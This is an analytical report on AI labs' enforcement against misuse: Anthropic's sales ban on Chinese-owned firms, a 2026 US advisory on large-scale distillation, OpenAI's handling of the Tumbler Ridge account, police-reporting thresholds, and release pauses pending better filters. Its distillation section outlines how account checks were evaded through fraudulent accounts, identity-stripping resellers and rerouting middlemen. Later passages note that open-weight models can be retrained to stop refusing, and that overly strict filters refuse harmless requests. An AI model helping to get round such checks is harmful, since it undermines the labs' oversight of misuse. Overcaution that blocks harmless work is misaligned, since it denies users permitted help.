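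Anthropic argued that companies subject to Chinese law can be forced to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It said these companies might also use its models for military work, or copy the models and compete with American companies.

Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called the block the first such restriction by a US AI company. It reported that an executive had told the *Financial Times* the decision would cost revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars". Anthropic's revenue was then running at more than $5 billion a year, so if the executive meant $200 million to $300 million a year, the company gave up roughly 4% to 6% of its revenue. Company-1, the customer at the centre of the Supermicro case, brought in a similar share of Supermicro's sales.

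Anthropic's refusal to sell to these companies is good evidence that a lab will sometimes turn away paying customers when no law requires it. The refusal also served Anthropic's interests, because it kept the technology from possible competitors, and Anthropic could hardly lobby for strict export controls while selling to the same companies. Anthropic's leaders made the decision, and outsiders can't check the estimate of what it cost, which comes from an executive with an interest in making the decision look generous.

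The policy also affects companies that pose no obvious threat. By its wording, it covers Volvo Cars, a Swedish carmaker mostly owned by China's Geely, regardless of what its engineers want a model for. But a company that wants to hide its owners can use a front company. The Decoder mentions reports that Chinese companies have set up subsidiaries in Singapore to get around controls, and Megaspeed's history shows how hard it can be to tell who is behind a company there.

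### Copying a model through its answers

A year later, on 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an advisory about distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a more capable one. They accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying American models this way on a huge scale since at least late 2024.

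Some of the alleged copying came after Anthropic's exclusion. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that Alibaba allegedly distilled Anthropic's Claude in late 2025, and that Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) from Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Moonshot allegedly copied 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.

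The agencies describe a system built to defeat account checks. The companies allegedly opened fraudulent accounts, spread their requests across many of them, and went through cloud providers and resellers that removed identifying information. They also used "transfer stations", a grey market of middlemen who forward requests through permitted countries. When a lab blocked one route, the requests automatically switched to another.

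Revenue explains very little of the labs' failure to stop distillation. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, a lab would earn $25,000 from a billion tokens and $250,000 from ten billion, while helping a competitor build a similar model and sell it for less. Labs therefore have a strong reason to want distillation stopped, so deception and poor visibility are much better explanations of why they didn't stop it.

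The conflict between enforcing a lab's rules and keeping its revenue may be stronger when the customer is a reseller. A reseller with a few customers who distill the lab's models, meaning they train other models on the outputs, may also bring in thousands of lawful customers. If the lab cuts off the reseller, it loses them all. The lab could instead require the reseller to identify its customers, but the reseller would then be screening the people who pay it.

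China denies the accusations. A spokesman for its Washington embassy called them an attack on the country's AI development. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the Chinese ministry's response to an earlier American accusation against Moonshot, describes distillation as widespread in both countries. Labs do distil models, including their own, for ordinary purposes. The agencies called the alleged copying malicious because of its scale and the efforts to hide it. Outsiders can't easily test the claims because only the labs and their resellers can see the traffic. The labs also gain if governments treat their Chinese competitors as copyists.

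The advisory created no legal duty. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) summarises its advice to AI companies, which is mainly to improve detection and share information with one another. The agencies also suggested that labs secretly alter their answers to suspected distillers, while telling legitimate researchers about the changes. The Next Web points out that an ordinary customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. A software company testing its product with a million automated requests, for example, might look much like a distiller. The company could appeal if the lab closed its account, but it wouldn't know to appeal if the lab secretly altered its answers.

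### The Tumbler Ridge account

In February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed five students and a teacher at a school before killing herself, according to the authorities. She had already killed her mother and half-brother at home. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 and hadn't told the police.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister later that month (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system had detected the account, and employees then considered whether to ban it and whether to report it. They did not report it because they saw no "credible and imminent planning", OpenAI's threshold for contacting the police.

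TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) describes a debate among OpenAI staff over whether to report the user to police. Edelson, a law firm representing victims, writes in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that roughly a dozen employees reviewed the account, that some of them wanted to contact Canadian police, and that the company's leaders decided against it.

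By then OpenAI had already given up the user's payments, so calling the police about her wouldn't have cost it any more of her money. A general policy of calling the police might cost it revenue, because people tell ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and some would stop if they thought OpenAI often passed this on. OpenAI also gave a reason unrelated to money, telling the *Globe and Mail*, in a statement quoted by Edelson, that too many referrals could cause "distress" to a young person if officers turned up unannounced.

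*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that 30 people who were at the school sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September. Their complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the department responsible for public relations, under Chris Lehane, overruled them. The plaintiffs make part of this allegation "on information and belief", meaning they believe it but can't yet prove it.

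OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. Kwon said the investigators report to him and that public relations plays no part in such decisions. The plaintiffs' account would mean that managers who cared about the company's image overruled the staff who knew most about the threat, while Kwon's would mean that trained people applied a threshold that turned out to be too high. Internal messages should help settle the matter, as they did at TD Bank, but so far only OpenAI has the full record.

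When British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, the province's attorney general said the company had refused to share the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI's policy is to give governments user data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens someone's life or safety (OpenAI, 2026). This protects users from officials who ask without legal process, but it also means that an elected government couldn't check whether OpenAI had made a reasonable decision.

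British Columbia asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). That depends on what the police would have done, which nobody can know. OpenAI wants Canadian courts to hear the victims' lawsuits, arguing that much of the evidence about what caused the shooting is in British Columbia, including the records of police, schools and mental health services (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026).

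### What OpenAI changed

Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police. O'Leary told the minister that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, because a user may not reveal the target, method and timing of an attack in a chat. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. She wrote that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025.

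OpenAI had begun working on the criteria with outside experts "several months" before the letter, and so before the shooting. It seems not to have used the criteria to review accounts it had already banned, because it would presumably have found this one.

The user also got around the ban by opening a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognising people it had banned, but the company found the account only after her name became public. O'Leary promised better detection of returning users and a direct line to Canadian police.

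These changes are voluntary, and OpenAI could reverse them, though it has a strong reason to keep them while it faces dozens of lawsuits. Victims can sue over a threat that OpenAI missed, but someone who gets a needless visit from the police is much less likely to sue. As with banks and suspicious activity reports, the safest course for the company may therefore be to report too much.

### How many innocent people to report

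Even an accurate system will report many innocent people, because very few users are planning to kill anyone. Suppose a lab has 500 million users, of whom 100 are planning a killing and have mentioned it. With a high threshold, the lab reports 30 of the 100 and one in ten million of the other users. With a low threshold, it reports 90 and one in 100,000. These figures are invented, but real ones would probably show a similar pattern:

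| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Planned killings reported | 30 | 90 |
| Planned killings missed | 70 | 10 |
| Innocent people reported | 50 | 5,000 |

The lower threshold finds another 60 killers but also leads to 4,950 more innocent people being reported, or about 83 for each additional killer. Many people would accept 83 needless police visits to prevent a murder, but they might hesitate if a few visits ended badly, or if the police received so many reports that they stopped taking them seriously. Novelists and depressed teenagers would probably receive more than their share of visits.

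Reporting some users to the police also reduces the privacy of the rest, because the lab has to examine everyone's conversations to find the few it reports. Most labs already scan conversations for misuse at their own discretion, but a legal duty to report would make that scanning closer to a police search.

Canadians have disagreed about whether to create a legal standard for when AI labs must report users. Emily Laidlaw, a legal scholar, thought such a standard was unlikely to "differ very much" from the policy OpenAI already said it had (Lethbridge Herald, 2026). If she is right, such a law in force in June 2025 might have changed nothing. After reports that the minister might press labs to report more from private chats, *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* (Geist, 2026) opposed extending a planned online harms law to chatbots.

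The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* objects that no Canadian regulator could examine OpenAI's decision. But the Centre opposes simply requiring companies to monitor and report private conversations, and would rather regulate how companies design their products and safety procedures.

In June 2026 the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, which would create a Digital Safety Commission with power over social media and AI chatbots. Labs would have a duty to act responsibly and would need procedures for conversations involving self-harm, suicide or violence (insauga, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*, 2026). The regulator could impose large fines (Osman and Patriquin, *Online harms bill would give new regulator power to slap massive fines*, 2026). If the regulator could read a sample of the conversations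 a lab decided not to report, it could judge the lab's threshold for reporting. Nobody outside OpenAI could judge OpenAI's threshold in 2025. The bill's effect will depend on the detailed rules.

### Holding back models until the filters improve

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. The pause had already delayed some launches. He wrote that the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models required (quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

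Some news reports confused the pause on releases with another announcement in the same essay, that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. In delaying training, the lab was policing itself. The pause temporarily withheld the models from all customers, not just particular ones, and is closer to user enforcement because Anthropic was worried about what customers might do with the models and whether its filters would stop them.

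Amodei called such delays "costly" but gave no figure. Anthropic could keep selling its existing models, so it lost only the extra revenue that new ones would have brought and any customers who left for a competitor's better model. The company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others.

Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on the Nasdaq that month, rose about 7% after the announcement. One day's price is weak evidence, especially as there were rumours that Anthropic had used AI to find new ways of breaking encryption. Shareholders may have concluded that a model worth delaying must be very powerful. They may feel differently if competitors keep releasing models and Anthropic doesn't.

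Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that responsible behaviour can benefit a lab. He says he asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies often then become more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that commercial incentives can also spur "a race to the bottom". Both effects are possible because a talented engineer or a large bank may notice that a lab has better safeguards, while an ordinary user is more likely to notice that it refuses too many harmless requests.

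Anthropic alone decides when its filters are good enough. Three organisations, METR, SecureBio and Accenture, now provide some outside scrutiny through evaluators who work inside the company with "employee-like access" to its models. This is far more than UPS or TD Bank allowed before the authorities forced them. But Anthropic chose the evaluators, as the factories in Gujarat chose their auditors, and it can presumably ask them to leave. A week or two before the announcement, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

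### What outsiders can't measure

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining safety systems are "the same people who make money from it". The embedded evaluators are a partial exception, and the UK's AI Security Institute has tried to break several labs' safeguards with the labs' cooperation. But none of the laws in the EU, California or New York provides for regular undercover tests of the kind US states run on tobacco shops.

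It is hard to judge from the numbers labs publish how accurately they enforce their rules. If 1% of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans were mistakes, it wrongly banned 114,000 accounts, and if 10% were, more than a million. A count of successful appeals would help a little, but many people open an account elsewhere instead of appealing. It is even harder to measure how many dangerous users a lab fails to notice. A rise in bans, like a rise in banks' suspicious activity reports, could mean either stricter enforcement or more criminals.

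It is hard to tell whether an AI lab is putting growth ahead of enforcement. A company that promises investors rapid growth has a reason to set its filters leniently, but nobody has published messages showing that OpenAI or Anthropic did so. At UPS and TD Bank, the public learned why enforcement had failed only when prosecutors or a court obtained the companies' records.

### Where a banned user can go

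A banned user's easiest option is to open another account, as the user in Tumbler Ridge did. They can also try a different lab. In a February 2026 report on malicious uses, OpenAI observed that people who run influence campaigns or abuse AI in other ways may use several models at different stages of their work. Banning such a person from one lab's models would still leave them with the others.

Open-weight models give users a more complete way to escape this policing. A developer publishes the numbers that make up such a model, and anyone can download it and run it on their own computers, where the developer cannot read their requests or close their accounts. The developer may have trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, but people with technical skill can train it to stop refusing. Many of the largest models will run on 16 or fewer rented chips, which would cost at most about $32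 an hour at the hourly rate of $2 per chip assumed for the cloud contracts. That rental is far too small to trigger any check on computing power.

Like the shadow fleet, these models put refused customers beyond the reach of the companies that refused them, and lawful customers use them too. China Economic Review's *US advisory says China's open-source AI threatens US lead* reports that Chinese models, helped by low prices, dominate usage rankings on two popular platforms. A lab whose filters block too many harmless requests may therefore lose honest customers to them, as strict emissions testers in New York lost drivers to more lenient garages nearby.

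Banned users can switch to open-weight models, and how much this weakens enforcement depends on what they want. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best models overall. Someone who wants a patient listener for violent fantasies, or help writing a fraudulent email, will hardly notice the gap. A hacker who needs an ability that only the newest models have must wait. If open models are six months behind, a lab that keeps such an ability from hackers gives software companies up to six months to find and repair the weaknesses it would expose. If distillation cuts the gap to three months, the companies have half as long, so a lab that fails to stop distillers also shortens the protection its filters provide against hackers.

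Reporting a user to the police has an advantage over banning them, because switching to another model doesn't undo a report. If OpenAI had reported a user who left ChatGPT for a downloaded model in June 2025, the police would still have known their name. But a lab can only report people whose use it has seen, and someone who expects to be reported has good reason to start with an open-weight model and never open an account.
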